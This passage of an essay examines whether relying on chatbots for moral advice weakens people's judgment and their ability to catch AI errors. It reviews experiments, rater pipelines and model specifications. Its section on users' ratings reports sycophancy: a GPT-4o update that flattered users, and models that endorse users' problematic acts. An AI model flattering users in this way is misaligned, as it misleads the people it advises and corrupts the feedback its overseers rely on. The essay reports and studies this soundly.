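| Small talk (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The paper's summary describes the effect as growing stronger over the two weeks, but the researchers found no significant difference between the ratings just after the conversation and the later ones. The safer conclusion is that the shift lasted. People who give an unusually high or low rating also tend to give a more moderate one next time. Because the chatbot was pushing them toward more moderate ratings too, this tendency could be mistaken for the chatbot's effect. The researchers report that further checks ruled this out.

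The study had few participants, so the size of the shift is uncertain. The chatbot was also meant to change participants' minds, so the result doesn't show what happens when an ordinary chatbot answers a question. Participants rated the same eight scenarios each time, so some may have remembered the rating they gave after the conversation and repeated it.

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, ran a larger study in three waves. They recruited 160 people and analysed the 124 who completed it properly. Participants first judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed the same dilemmas with one of two chatbots and judged them again. Two weeks after that, they judged them alone again. One chatbot argued from utilitarian principles and the other from deontological principles, which treat some acts as wrong even when they do more good than harm.

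The researchers wanted to measure the two leanings separately, because a person can care strongly about both rules and results. They used a method called process dissociation. In ten of the dilemmas, a harmful act brings a larger benefit, so the two theories conflict. In the other ten, the benefit is too small to justify the harm, so both theories reject it. If a person rejects the harm in a share *C* of the conflict dilemmas and a share *A* of the agreement dilemmas, the standard formulas are:

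- utilitarian leaning: *U* = *A* − *C*
- deontological leaning: *D* = *C* / (1 − *U*)

Someone who rejects nine of the ten harms in the agreement dilemmas and five of the ten in the conflict dilemmas has a *U* of 0.4 and a *D* of about 0.83. If a chatbot persuades this person to accept two more harms in the conflict dilemmas, *U* rises to 0.6 and *D* falls to 0.75. The person now leans more towards results, but neither score measures how well they judge.

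Each chatbot moved people in its own direction. Just after the discussions, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in deontological leaning and 0.98 in utilitarian leaning. Two weeks later the differences were 0.53 and 0.73, so more than half of each remained. But everyone in the experiment talked to a chatbot, so the results can't show how people would have changed without one.

A second experiment, with 274 Americans, added a group without a chatbot. After judging the dilemmas, everyone rated 11 public policies that the chatbots hadn't discussed, such as compulsory organ donation. The deontological chatbot made people lean more towards rules, and this leaning was associated with less support for the policies. The utilitarian chatbot also shifted people's leanings, but didn't have a similar effect on their views of the policies.

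This experiment comes closest to the withdrawal test, since people were randomly assigned to have the AI or not and then judged new cases alone. But it didn't measure their ability to judge. Opposing compulsory organ donation doesn't make someone a worse judge than supporting it. If anything, people who apply a principle from trolley-style dilemmas to public policy have shown that they can still reason from one.

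| Study | Chance decided who got no AI? | New cases without AI? | Measured ability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, mathematics | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Liu and colleagues, fractions | Yes | Yes, within minutes | Yes |
| Budzyń and colleagues, colonoscopy | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pedersen and colleagues, colonoscopy | No | Yes | Yes |
| Teng and colleagues, moral ratings | No, everyone used both chatbots | No, same scenarios | No |
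| Lyu and colleagues, three waves | No, everyone had a chatbot | No, same dilemmas | No |
| Lyu and colleagues, policies | Yes | Yes, in the same session | No |

Both moral studies therefore show verdict shift. Neither deprived participants of practice, the supposed cause of atrophy. Participants in the three-wave study exchanged about two and a half messages per dilemma with the chatbot and then decided for themselves, so they probably thought harder about right and wrong that week than they usually do.

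*A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* found that work on moral deskilling is still mostly conceptual. The review looked for evidence of harm and collected 937 papers, 584 of them empirical. Only 21 of the empirical papers were about AI, and these relied heavily on self-reports. The review's database searches ended in August 2025, but a later search of preprints posted since June 2025 also found no study that took AI away and then measured how well people judged new moral cases. That search did not cover medical and psychological databases, so such a study may exist.

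Measuring moral ability is difficult but probably not impossible. Researchers could write cases that each contain an easily missed consideration, like the fact that nobody had asked Ana's sister. They would count how many of these a person notices alone, then point out the rest and ask the person whether those matter. That would measure people against their own standards, so the researchers wouldn't have to decide which moral theory is correct.

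A trial would need about 400 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a loss of 0.2 standard deviations, roughly the drop in the better of the two fraction experiments. The bigger problem is how long it would have to run. If participants took one moral question a month to a chatbot, they would have handed over only six after half a year, too few to expect much change. It might be more informative to recruit people who already ask a chatbot about most of their moral problems and have a random half stop for several months. If heavy use had weakened their judgment, those who stopped should get better at noticing what a case involves.

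Fan cites a trial by Kumar and colleagues on communicating with empathy, a skill related to moral judgment. An AI evaluated and guided 968 people as they practised, and they improved by nearly one standard deviation on most measures. The participants did the work themselves, so the trial doesn't show what would happen if an AI wrote the kind words for them, but a similar design could test that too.

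### How much carries over to moral judgment?

The argument for applying these results to moral judgment is that it uses some of the same abilities. Noticing that a care plan ignores the carer's wishes is a bit like noticing a flat, pale growth on a screen, because the hard part is seeing what nobody has pointed out. Software that marks growths and a chatbot that lists considerations both direct people's attention, and people who get used to that may search less carefully. Weighing a brother's years of nursing against a clear will is more like solving a problem in several steps, which people can do themselves or leave to AI.

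The way people use AI for moral questions makes the comparison more worrying. Students seem to do worst afterwards when they ask AI for answers. In the conversations that *Who's in Charge?* rated as high-risk for value judgments, nearly all the users were asking for a verdict. If people learn moral judgment the way they learn fractions, these users are using AI in the way that teaches them least.

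But most adults are not novices at moral judgment. Experiments found the clearest harms in people who were still learning, such as the Turkish students and the programmers using a new library, while the evidence on experienced doctors is mixed. By analogy, these results give much more reason to worry that teenagers will never develop the skill than that Ana will lose hers.

The amount of exposure also differs. In the later months of the Polish study, the software was on in more than half of the colonoscopies, so the doctors often used it in the same task on which the researchers tested them. Only the few people who take most of their difficult moral questions to a chatbot come close to that much exposure.

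The biggest difference between the fraction experiments and moral judgment is feedback. Anyone who gave a wrong answer in the experiments saw the correct solution on the same screen, but people seldom receive a correction after a moral mistake.

This makes a loss of moral skill harder to notice, and so harder to reverse. A student who fails an exam after months of copying answers knows that something is wrong and can start studying. Ana gets no grade if she becomes worse at noticing what a plan leaves out, and her decisions may feel as sound to her as before.

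Colonoscopy lies somewhere in between. A laboratory can tell doctors what they removed, but a doctor who overlooks a growth may not find out for years, if ever. The Polish centres could detect a decline only because they kept records of hundreds of examinations and someone compared the rates. Nobody keeps comparable records of people's moral judgments, so a decline of the same size could go unnoticed.

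A loss of effort may carry over to moral judgment more easily than a loss of ability. Participants whose chatbot had just been taken away could often still do fractions, but in the first experiment they gave up more readily. People used to quick moral verdicts might likewise find it tiresome to think a case through, even if they would judge it well once they tried. For example, a family deciding who will look after an aunt can agree to the first plan that sounds reasonable, which is much like skipping a fraction problem.

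## Does weaker judgment mean that fewer AI errors are noticed?

A loss of moral skill matters for value correction only if people who have lost it catch fewer of the moral errors in AI answers. People may miss an error because they can't tell a flawed answer from a sound one, or because they can but object only when they feel very sure. Signal detection theory can be used to measure these two causes separately.

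### Sensitivity and threshold

In this theory, each answer seems wrong to the reviewer to some degree. Flawed answers seem more wrong on average than sound ones, but a clumsy sound answer can seem more wrong than a persuasive flawed one. Sensitivity, written *d′* ("d-prime"), is the difference between how wrong flawed and sound answers seem on average, measured in standard deviations. The threshold is how wrong an answer has to seem before the reviewer flags it.

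Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot gives 100 moral answers, of which 20 are flawed, and that three people review all of them.

| Reviewer | Flawed answers flagged (of 20) | Sound answers flagged (of 80) | Sensitivity *d′* | Threshold *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 14 | 8 | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| More trusting | 8 | 2 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Less able | 10 | 20 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

The careful reviewer flags 70 per cent of the flawed answers (the hit rate, *H*) and 10 per cent of the sound ones (the false-alarm rate, *F*). The function *z* turns each rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so that *z*(0.70) is 0.52 and *z*(0.10) is −1.28. The two measures are then:

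- *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) = 0.52 − (−1.28) = 1.80
- *c* = −½ × [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)] = −½ × (0.52 − 1.28) = 0.38

The trusting reviewer's rates are 40 and 2.5 per cent, so *d′* is −0.25 − (−1.96) = 1.71. The less able reviewer's rates are 50 and 25 per cent, so *d′* is 0 − (−0.67) = 0.67. A higher *c* means that the reviewer objects less readily. The trusting reviewer is therefore almost as good as the careful one at telling sound answers from flawed ones, but objects much less readily. The less able reviewer objects about as readily as the careful one, but often to sound answers.

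The trusting reviewer misses the most errors of the three, with 12 against 10 for the less able reviewer. But the less able reviewer objects to sound answers more often. Only 10 of the less able reviewer's 30 objections are to flawed answers, compared with 8 of the trusting reviewer's 10. So moral deskilling might not reduce the number of errors that people flag, but it might leave a developer with many more unfounded complaints and no easy way to pick out the good ones.

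A warning or a reward for accuracy could help the trusting reviewer a great deal. If it lowered their threshold to the careful reviewer's, they would flag about 14 flawed answers and 9 sound ones. The less able reviewer needs practice or training, because changing the threshold helps them much less. They could catch 14 flawed answers only by also flagging about 35 sound ones.

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) note that success at catching errors depends on how detectable the errors are as well as on how capable the overseer is. They count judgments of justice and fairness among the tasks of people who oversee AI. In the experiments on moral advice, people resisted absurd reasons, which takes little skill. As developers remove the crude mistakes, the remaining ones are harder to see, so a reviewer's sensitivity (*d′*) can fall even if the reviewer's skill does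 not.

People also have good reason to object less as AI improves. If only 2 answers in 100 were flawed and the careful reviewer still flagged flawed and sound answers at the same rates, they would flag one or two flawed answers and about ten sound ones. Someone whose objections are nearly always unfounded will sensibly make fewer of them. Correction could therefore weaken even if people's judgment did not, because errors had become rare.

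### When people stop saying "I don't know"

Sensible trust is hard to distinguish from excessive trust when the adviser is usually right. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, avoided this problem by using an AI that was nearly always wrong. In five experiments with 3,132 people, they asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. Text on the internet seldom mentions such details, so the language model made up its answers. Participants could always decline to answer.

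In the first two experiments, people without AI left 36 and 44 per cent of the questions unanswered. Among people who could ask the AI, the figures were 6 and 3 per cent. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared on the screen automatically, and the share of unanswered questions fell from 35 per cent to 1 per cent.

In the later experiments, when there was no reward for accuracy, people without AI got 27.5 per cent of the questions right and people with AI got 9.2 per cent. Those with AI attempted more questions but got fewer right, so some of them must have given up correct answers that they knew or could have guessed. In the one experiment that measured confidence, they were also much more confident, averaging 76 out of 100 compared with 30 for those without AI.

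The researchers then offered some participants 10 cents for each right answer and took away 10 cents for each wrong one. In the experiment where they reminded people of this before every question, those with AI said "I don't know" 8 per cent of the time instead of 2, and got 16 per cent right instead of 11. They also consulted the AI on an average of 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3. But they still got far fewer answers right than people without AI, who got 27 or 28 per cent right.

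Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that AI changes people's willingness to judge for themselves but not their ability to do so. That is plausible, since 10 cents can't give people knowledge they lack, such as the colour of a turtle. In the three reviewers' terms, this would be a change of threshold. The study can't confirm this because it included almost no correct AI answers. Someone who had become suspicious of everything the AI produced would have done as well as someone who could tell its good answers from its bad ones.

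The result could matter a good deal for moral questions. People often ask someone else because they are unsure. If Ana had felt unsure about the plan for her aunt, she might have called her sister, who would have told her what was wrong with it. But most people have no opinion about the turtle, whereas Ana has known her sister all her life and has some sense of how she would react. People may hold on to their doubts better when they have their own knowledge to weigh against the AI's answer. The researchers leave open whether people would give up "I don't know" as readily with an AI that is usually right.

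### Right and wrong answers mixed together

To measure sensitivity, an experiment has to include both good and bad advice. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) did this with seven puzzles that each have an intuitive but wrong answer. In a classic puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give the right answer on some puzzles and the intuitive wrong one on others, always with a short explanation.

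The first experiment had 359 participants. Those without a chatbot solved 46 per cent of the puzzles. Those with one solved 71 per cent when it was set to give right answers and about 32 per cent when it was set to give wrong ones. They consulted it on a little over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed right answers 93 per cent of the time and wrong answers 80 per cent of the time. They were more confident than people without a chatbot, and those who had received more wrong answers were not noticeably less confident.

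Shaw and Nave call adopting an AI's answer with hardly any scrutiny "cognitive surrender". The 80 per cent figure overstates how common this was, because the wrong answers were ones that people tend to reach by themselves, and participants without a chatbot got more than half of the puzzles wrong. Many who followed a wrong answer had probably already thought of it and took the chatbot's reply as confirmation. The 14-point drop in accuracy is a clearer measure of the harm from bad advice.

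In the third experiment, some of the 450 participants received a bonus for each correct answer and learned after each puzzle whether they had got it right. The table shows how often people rejected the chatbot's answer after consulting it. The *d′* values are rough calculations from the published percentages.

| | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus or feedback | 20.0% | 12.4% | 0.3 |
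| Bonus and feedback | 42.3% | 7.8% | 1.2 |

With the bonus and feedback, people rejected more of the chatbot's wrong answers and fewer of its right ones, so they had become better at telling the two apart, not just more suspicious. Their threshold for rejecting an answer hardly changed. The direction of the improvement is clear, but the exact values deserve little weight because the calculation pools everyone's answers and people chose when to consult the chatbot.

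This complicates the contrast between the trusting reviewer and the less able one. The participants with no bonus had a very low *d′*, as someone who lacks the skill would. But they had been assigned to that group at random, so they were presumably as good at puzzles as the others and mostly weren't checking. A low *d′* can therefore mean that people have lost an ability or that they aren't using it, and we can only find out which by testing them when they have a reason to try.

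Feedback may account for much of the effect, but the experiment can't separate it from the effect of the bonus. That matters for moral advice, because an employer can pay raters to be careful, but nobody can tell Ana a few seconds after each decision whether she got it right. People also catch fewer errors when they are hurried. Across the three experiments, when people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they rejected its answer and solved the puzzle themselves about 20 per cent of the time. A 30-second limit lowered this share by about 12 percentage points, to 6 per cent. A user who clicks thumbs-up before moving on to the next question probably spends less than 30 seconds checking the answer.

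The same experiments contain some of the best evidence that ability helps people catch AI errors. Participants took a two-minute test of fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. Those who scored one standard deviation higher had 63 per cent lower odds of following a wrong answer rather than correcting it. Trust in AI had an even stronger association, as the odds of following a wrong answer were more than four times as high for each additional standard deviation of trust. The link with intelligence was clear in the first experiment and in the combined results, but it didn't appear in the second experiment's figures on who followed the chatbot.

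People with more ability seem to notice more errors in puzzles, but it's less clear that moral judgment works the same way. Anyone who works out that the ball costs 5 cents can see that 10 is wrong, because the puzzle has only one answer. But several plans for Ana's aunt might be acceptable, so Ana could reach a sensible one and still fail to see what is wrong with the chatbot's different plan. Shaw and Nave list moral judgment among the kinds of thinking that future studies should test.

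### Bias that people don't see

Some experiments on writing assistants come closer to moral questions. For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), researchers asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Two thirds had an assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences and that the researchers had instructed to favour one side. Afterwards, 45 per cent of those whose assistant favoured social media said it is good for society, compared with 35 per cent of those who wrote alone.

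Few participants noticed that the assistant was biased. When it argued for the view they already held, 10 per cent disagreed that its suggestions were balanced and reasonable, compared with 30 per cent when it argued against their view. Participants were randomly assigned to an assistant, so it's unlikely that one group was much better at spotting bias. People seem to notice bias mainly when it goes against their own views.

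This suggests that verdict shift could weaken error detection even if nobody loses any skill. Once the chatbot has persuaded Ana that cost matters most in family care, its advice no longer conflicts with her views, and she has less reason to look for what it leaves out. The comparison is a little uncertain because the researchers asked people about their earlier views only after the writing task. Some participants whom the assistant had persuaded may have wrongly remembered agreeing with it all along.

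A team that included Mor Naaman, an information scientist at Cornell University who worked on the 2023 study, followed it up with two experiments. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, more than 2,500 people wrote short essays on questions such as whether the death penalty should be illegal and whether felons should be allowed to vote. Those who saw biased suggestions moved almost half a point towards the AI's position on a five-point scale. About three-quarters of the people with AI support called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced".

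That figure may overstate how much people missed. One suggestion was that the death penalty violates the US Constitution's ban on cruel and unusual punishment. This is a respectable argument, and someone could call it reasonable while knowing that it gives only one side. A person who sees a few suggestions in a single essay also cannot know that the assistant would push everyone the same way.

The failure of warnings is stronger evidence that people did not notice the bias. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* reports that the researchers told some people before they wrote that the AI would be biased, and told others afterwards that it had been. "Nothing helped," Naaman said. If people had seen the bias but been reluctant to object, a warning should have made some difference.

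Perhaps the warning was too vague to be useful, since participants learned that there was a bias but not what to look for. Or people may never have judged the suggestions the way a reviewer judges an answer. Even participants who accepted none of the suggested text changed their views. They had already rejected the suggestions, so a lower threshold for rejection could not have protected them. Signal detection describes how people decide whether to accept an answer, so it may not capture this kind of influence at all.

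None of these experiments shows a loss of moral ability. They changed what people saw for a few minutes and then measured their opinions, some of which may have changed for good reasons.

### What makes people check?

Outside the laboratory, whether people look for errors may matter as much as how well they can spot them. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 319 people who used generative AI at work at least weekly. Participants said they had thought critically in 59 per cent of the 936 tasks they described. They were less likely to say so when they had more confidence in the AI's ability to do the task, and more likely when they had more confidence in their own.

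These are people's own accounts, given after the researchers had explained critical thinking to them, and someone who never thinks to check an answer may not remember failing to check. The survey also measured self-confidence, which differs from skill. Still, it suggests how deskilling could raise people's threshold as well as lower their sensitivity. Ana might trust the chatbot more and check it less if she sensed that she was out of practice. If she didn't notice, she would check as often as before but find fewer errors.

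In their examples of checking the AI's output, 125 participants described testing it against clear criteria, such as whether code runs, and 114 described comparing it with outside sources. Only 77 described using standards that are harder to spell out. A participant in social care, for instance, considered whether the AI's suggestion would work in a real care setting, where money and equipment are often short. Ana can't run the plan for her aunt on a computer to see if it fails, or look it up in a reference work. For moral advice, people have to rely mostly on the third kind of check, which depends most on their own judgment.

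When checking is difficult, people use shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues, in a review that adds no new data, describe users who take fluent writing or the presence of citations as a sign that an answer is accurate. Experienced programmers likewise assume that code is correct if it passes its automatic tests. Such a shortcut lowers sensitivity if good and bad answers share the feature it relies on. Chatbots, for example, write just as fluently when they fail to ask the sister.

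Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt, just as they learned which search results to trust. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an AI agent takes actions that the user has to supervise as they happen. This reply doesn't carry over to moral advice, because a chatbot that recommends a care plan is much more like a search engine. A better reply is that people learned to distrust bad search results by suffering the consequences, such as arriving at a restaurant that had closed. The consequences of bad moral advice often fall on somebody else, who may never mention them, so people could adapt well to a chatbot's factual errors but hardly at all to its moral ones.

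### The missing study

There appears to be no study that measures how well people judge moral cases alone and then counts the moral errors they catch in AI answers. *Evaluating Human Sensitivity to Gender Biased AI-Generated Content* (2026) is an experiment with related materials. It combines 20 gender-biased statements from Google's autocomplete, such as the claim that men suppress their feelings, with 20 that people wrote, and tests whether participants react differently when told that a statement may come from AI. Because it tests the effect of this label, it doesn't show whether people with better moral judgment notice more of the bias.

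A simple version of the missing study would have three steps.

1. Participants judge ten short moral cases without AI, and the researchers count how many easily missed considerations each person notices.
2. A week later, the same people read 40 AI answers to new cases. Half of the answers leave out something of this kind and half don't. Participants flag the answers they consider flawed and say why, so that a flag for an irrelevant reason doesn't count as a catch.
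3. The researchers calculate each person's *d′* and threshold, and check whether the score from the first step predicts either of them.

Participants should earn a bonus for accuracy, because otherwise a low *d′* might only mean they weren't trying. The researchers should also measure trust in AI and general reasoning ability, since Shaw and Nave linked trust to missing errors and reasoning ability to catching them, and should exclude omissions that a participant doesn't think matter. The sound answers would need care too, because a determined critic can find something missing from almost any short advice.

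If the scores were exact, about 200 people would give a good chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2. But a *d′* estimated from 40 answers could easily be off by half a point, so 500 people would be safer. That would still be a smaller and much quicker project than following people for years to see whether their judgment fades.

If unaided judgment predicted *d′* after the researchers controlled for general reasoning, that would be the first direct evidence that weaker judges catch fewer moral errors. If trust in AI and a high threshold for reporting errors accounted for most of the missed errors, deference would be the more urgent problem, and lost skill would matter less than the term "atrophy" implies.

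A correlation wouldn't show that losing moral skill causes people to miss errors, and no ethics board would let researchers damage people's moral judgment to find out. Researchers could instead try to improve the judgment of a random half of the participants, for instance by training them to ask whom a decision affects and whether those people had a say, and then test whether this half catches more omissions in AI answers.

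Developers could use a similar method on the people who rate their models, as long as people rather than AI reviewers do that work. Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting known errors, which they call canaries, in an AI system's output to see whether its overseers catch them. They caution that this is a form of workplace surveillance, which employers could misuse to grade their staff. A developer who planted moral errors every few months could learn whether raters were missing more of them over time. The test should also include sound answers, because a rater who had started objecting to everything would catch every planted error.

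## How do people's moral judgments reach the next model?

Ana's thumbs-up on the plan for her aunt can change the next model only if the company trains on it, and companies also get moral judgments from other sources. The table lists six routes by which human judgments reach a model. The speeds are rough estimates because developers seldom publish when they collected or used their data.

| Route | Whose judgment counts | How many people | How fast an error could get through |
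|---|---|---|---|
| Users' ratings | People who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Possibly millions | Days to weeks |
| Paid comparisons | Raters, and whoever writes their instructions | Dozens to thousands | Weeks to months |
| Human text | Anyone whose writing ends up in the training text | Many millions | A year or more |
| Written value specifications | The staff who write and approve them, and their advisers | Dozens | Months |
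| AI grading | The authors of the specification, and the model that applies it | Few directly | One training run |
| Outside pressure | Researchers, journalists, customers, legislators | Varies | Days for a scandal, years for a law |

### Users' ratings

The clearest public example of ratings changing a model is OpenAI's update of 25 April 2025 to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people so heavily that OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward that kept flattery in check. Users who tried the model before its release had liked it. Some expert testers had felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response.

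The public caught this error within days, but it was a crude one.

Developers disclose little about how they currently use ratings. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains how staff write the company's rules for its models and mentions a commitment not to optimise answers for revenue. It doesn't specify how much weight users' clicks get, and OpenAI adds that the Model Spec is not a complete account of its training. Anthropic's *Claude’s new constitution* lists several kinds of training data that Claude produces but doesn't mention user ratings. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much Ana's click counts, if at all.

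Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* that people rate responses more highly for giving them approval they haven't earned. This makes ratings a less reliable guide. The researchers first measured how often 11 models explicitly endorsed what a user had done. On general requests for advice, human advisers did so 39 per cent of the time. The reported average for the models was 47 per cent higher, which appears to mean percentage points and so a rate of about 86 per cent.

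The researchers then took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on who was in the wrong. They chose only posts where readers had voted against the writer. The models cleared the writer in 51 per cent of them. We can't tell from this figure alone whether the models were flattering the writers or making mistakes, because a model that answered at random would also have cleared about half of them.

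A third set contained 6,560 statements about problematic acts, such as deceiving someone. Each model typically took a clear side on about 1,400 of them. The models endorsed the act in 47 per cent of those clear answers, or roughly one in ten of all the statements.

Two experiments tested how such answers affect people. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in a quarrel from the forum and read either a flattering reply or one that agreed with the readers' vote. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with either a flattering chatbot or a more frank one. On a seven-point scale, those who got flattery rated themselves as more in the right, by 2.0 points in the imagined quarrels and 1.0 in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by about 1.5 points in the imagined quarrels and 0.5 in the real ones. Yet in both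 experiments they rated the replies about 9 per cent higher in quality, trusted the chatbot more, and were more inclined to use it again.

Everyone in these experiments got advice from an AI, so part of the gap may come from the franker version making people more self-critical. No one knows who was in the wrong in the real conflicts, either. But one exploratory result closely fits Ana's case. The flattering replies, which people rated higher, were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view.

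Cheng and colleagues infer that users' preference for flattering models rewards developers for building them, and the GPT-4o episode suggests this is correct. People presumably liked being told they were right long before chatbots, so this can happen without any loss of moral skill. But such a loss would leave fewer people able to recognize the flattery and discount it.

### How a slight preference becomes a habit

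Training can turn a narrow majority among raters into something a model does nearly every time. In the usual formula for a preference model, if a share *P* of raters prefer answer A to answer B, the difference between the two scores is:

- *r*(A) − *r*(B) = ln[*P* / (1 − *P*)]

Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for moving far from the starting model. If *β* is the strength of that penalty, training that runs to its ideal end point gives:

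- odds of A over B afterwards = odds before × exp([*r*(A) − *r*(B)] / *β*)

Suppose answer A is the chatbot's plan for Ana's aunt, and answer B is the same plan with the advice to ask her sister first. Raters who notice the omission choose B. Among those who don't, 60 per cent choose A because it is shorter and more reassuring. The model starts out giving each answer half the time, and *β* is 0.1. These numbers are all invented.

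| Raters who notice the omission | Raters who choose A | Score difference | How often the trained model gives A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 42% | −0.32 | 4% |
| 20% | 48% | −0.08 | 31% |
| 10% | 54% | 0.16 | 83% |

The tipping point comes when one rater in six notices the flaw. Above it, training works against the flawed answer, A, even if most raters see nothing wrong, so correction doesn't require the public to be moral experts. A modest loss of judgment has a large effect near the tipping point, but a fall from 60 to 40 per cent in the share of raters who notice would hardly matter, because the model would almost never give A in either case.

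In real training, however, a preference model learns from thousands of different questions and generalises between them, and developers usually stop well before the ideal end point. They can also add other rewards that have the opposite effect. The preference model in *Who's in Charge?* scored disempowering replies about the same as others, as one would expect near a tipping point, but this could have other causes.

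### Paid raters

Developers also pay people to compare answers, but the published numbers are old. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, the preference model learned from about 33,000 prompts, according to a textbook chapter from Manning. OpenAI's paper on the system reports that it used about 40 contractors and that most comparisons had only one judge. If the contractors had shared the work equally, each would have handled about 800 prompts, so one contractor's blind spot could have affected a fortieth of the data, usually without a second judge to catch it. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gives current numbers when it explains how it sets its models' values.

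Unlike Ana, paid raters have instructions and know what their answers are for. That knowledge can change what people choose. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, had people play the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Across five experiments, participants who knew that their responses would train an AI to make offers rejected more of the unfair ones, giving up money to do so, even when they would never face that AI. They continued to do this in a later session that did not train an AI.

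This is mostly good news for the correction of AI values. People insisted on fairer offers when they were teaching a machine than they otherwise did, so a rater who has become lax in private life may still be strict at work. But participants could easily recognise a stingy offer and needed only the will to reject it. A stronger will would not help a rater who can't see that an answer has left someone out. The effect may also not extend to ordinary users, who probably aren't thinking about training when they rate an answer.

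Raters can also have a chatbot make the comparison for them. In 2023 Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West paid 44 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to summarise medical abstracts, and estimated in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* that 33 to 46 per cent of them had used a language model. That figure is not a reliable estimate for people who compare moral advice today, because it is dated and because a chatbot saves far more effort in writing than in choosing between two finished answers.

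If a rater pastes both plans for the aunt into a chatbot and submits its choice, the developer unknowingly records the chatbot's choice as a human preference. A developer who openly uses an AI grader at least knows which model did the grading and can test it for blind spots.

### Text written by people, and by models

The text that a model learns from first has the most contributors and changes the most slowly. Much of it is older than chatbots, so even a sharp fall in the public's moral judgment this year would alter only a small part of it. Models learn from text like the frank verdicts on that Reddit forum. If they had simply copied those verdicts, they would not have cleared half of the writers, so later training may matter more than the initial text in such cases.

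AI can make this route faster. When Ana posts about her aunt on a carers' forum in words that the chatbot drafted, a later model may learn the chatbot's view as though it were hers. Developers also add AI-written text on purpose. Anthropic reports training Claude on documents about its constitution and stories about AIs behaving admirably, both written by language models to resemble the ordinary text used in the first stage of training.

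In the same work, Anthropic trained Claude on a small set of chats in which the model advises a user on an ethical dilemma. The rate of misconduct then fell to zero in a different kind of test, where the model faced a dilemma while working on its own with software tools. Training on flawed advice might affect behaviour just as widely, although Anthropic didn't test that. People could check the advice for flaws if the set were small enough to read in full.

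Public argument about a company's rules for its AI also enters the training text. Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, points out that discussion of the document will spread through the data and that nobody can cleanly filter it out, so later models, including those of other companies, will learn what people thought was wrong with the document. This helps correction if critics have noticed the faults.

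### Written rules and AI graders

In December 2022 Anthropic introduced a method that removed human raters from part of this process. *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes training a harmless assistant with no human labels for harmful answers. People's only input on harmfulness is a list of principles. The model first criticises and rewrites its own answers to follow the principles, and learns from the rewritten versions. A model then compares pairs of answers against the principles, and those comparisons replace human ones in the next phase.

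Anthropic now uses a much longer document, the constitution of January 2026. According to Anthropic, Claude uses this constitution to produce example conversations, answers that fit its values, and rankings of possible answers, all of which can train later versions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes similar arrangements more generally, in which several models edit answers, generate pairs for comparison, and filter the results for quality.

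Few people write these documents. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists five authors, 38 other staff and 16 outside commenters, including a priest and a bishop. At OpenAI, dozens of people have written parts of the Model Spec, any employee can propose a change, and a group from several departments approves the final text. The company tries to describe behaviour up to three months ahead of what its models currently do, so an error in the text could reach users within that time.

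On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to judge well when instructions don't cover a situation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the company writes the Spec and trains models to respect its boundaries, developers direct their own applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. Ana can tell the chatbot how to help her, but she has no direct say in what it is trained to treat as care.

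The documents don't fully determine what the models do. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI concedes its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Spec and is testing new ways to teach the values. Training can lag behind the text or teach something that conflicts with it. A model can also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently in a new situation.

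### Pressure from outside

Researchers, journalists and customers can change a model without rating its answers by persuading its developer that something is wrong. OpenAI lists public issues and feedback among the most frequent reasons it revises its Model Spec. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update* reports that OpenAI ran a pilot study with more than 1,000 users for an earlier version. With the October version, OpenAI asked the public where they disagree. The law also affects the Spec before any regulator acts, because OpenAI's legal staff help review it and some of its fixed rules exist to keep models from breaking the law.

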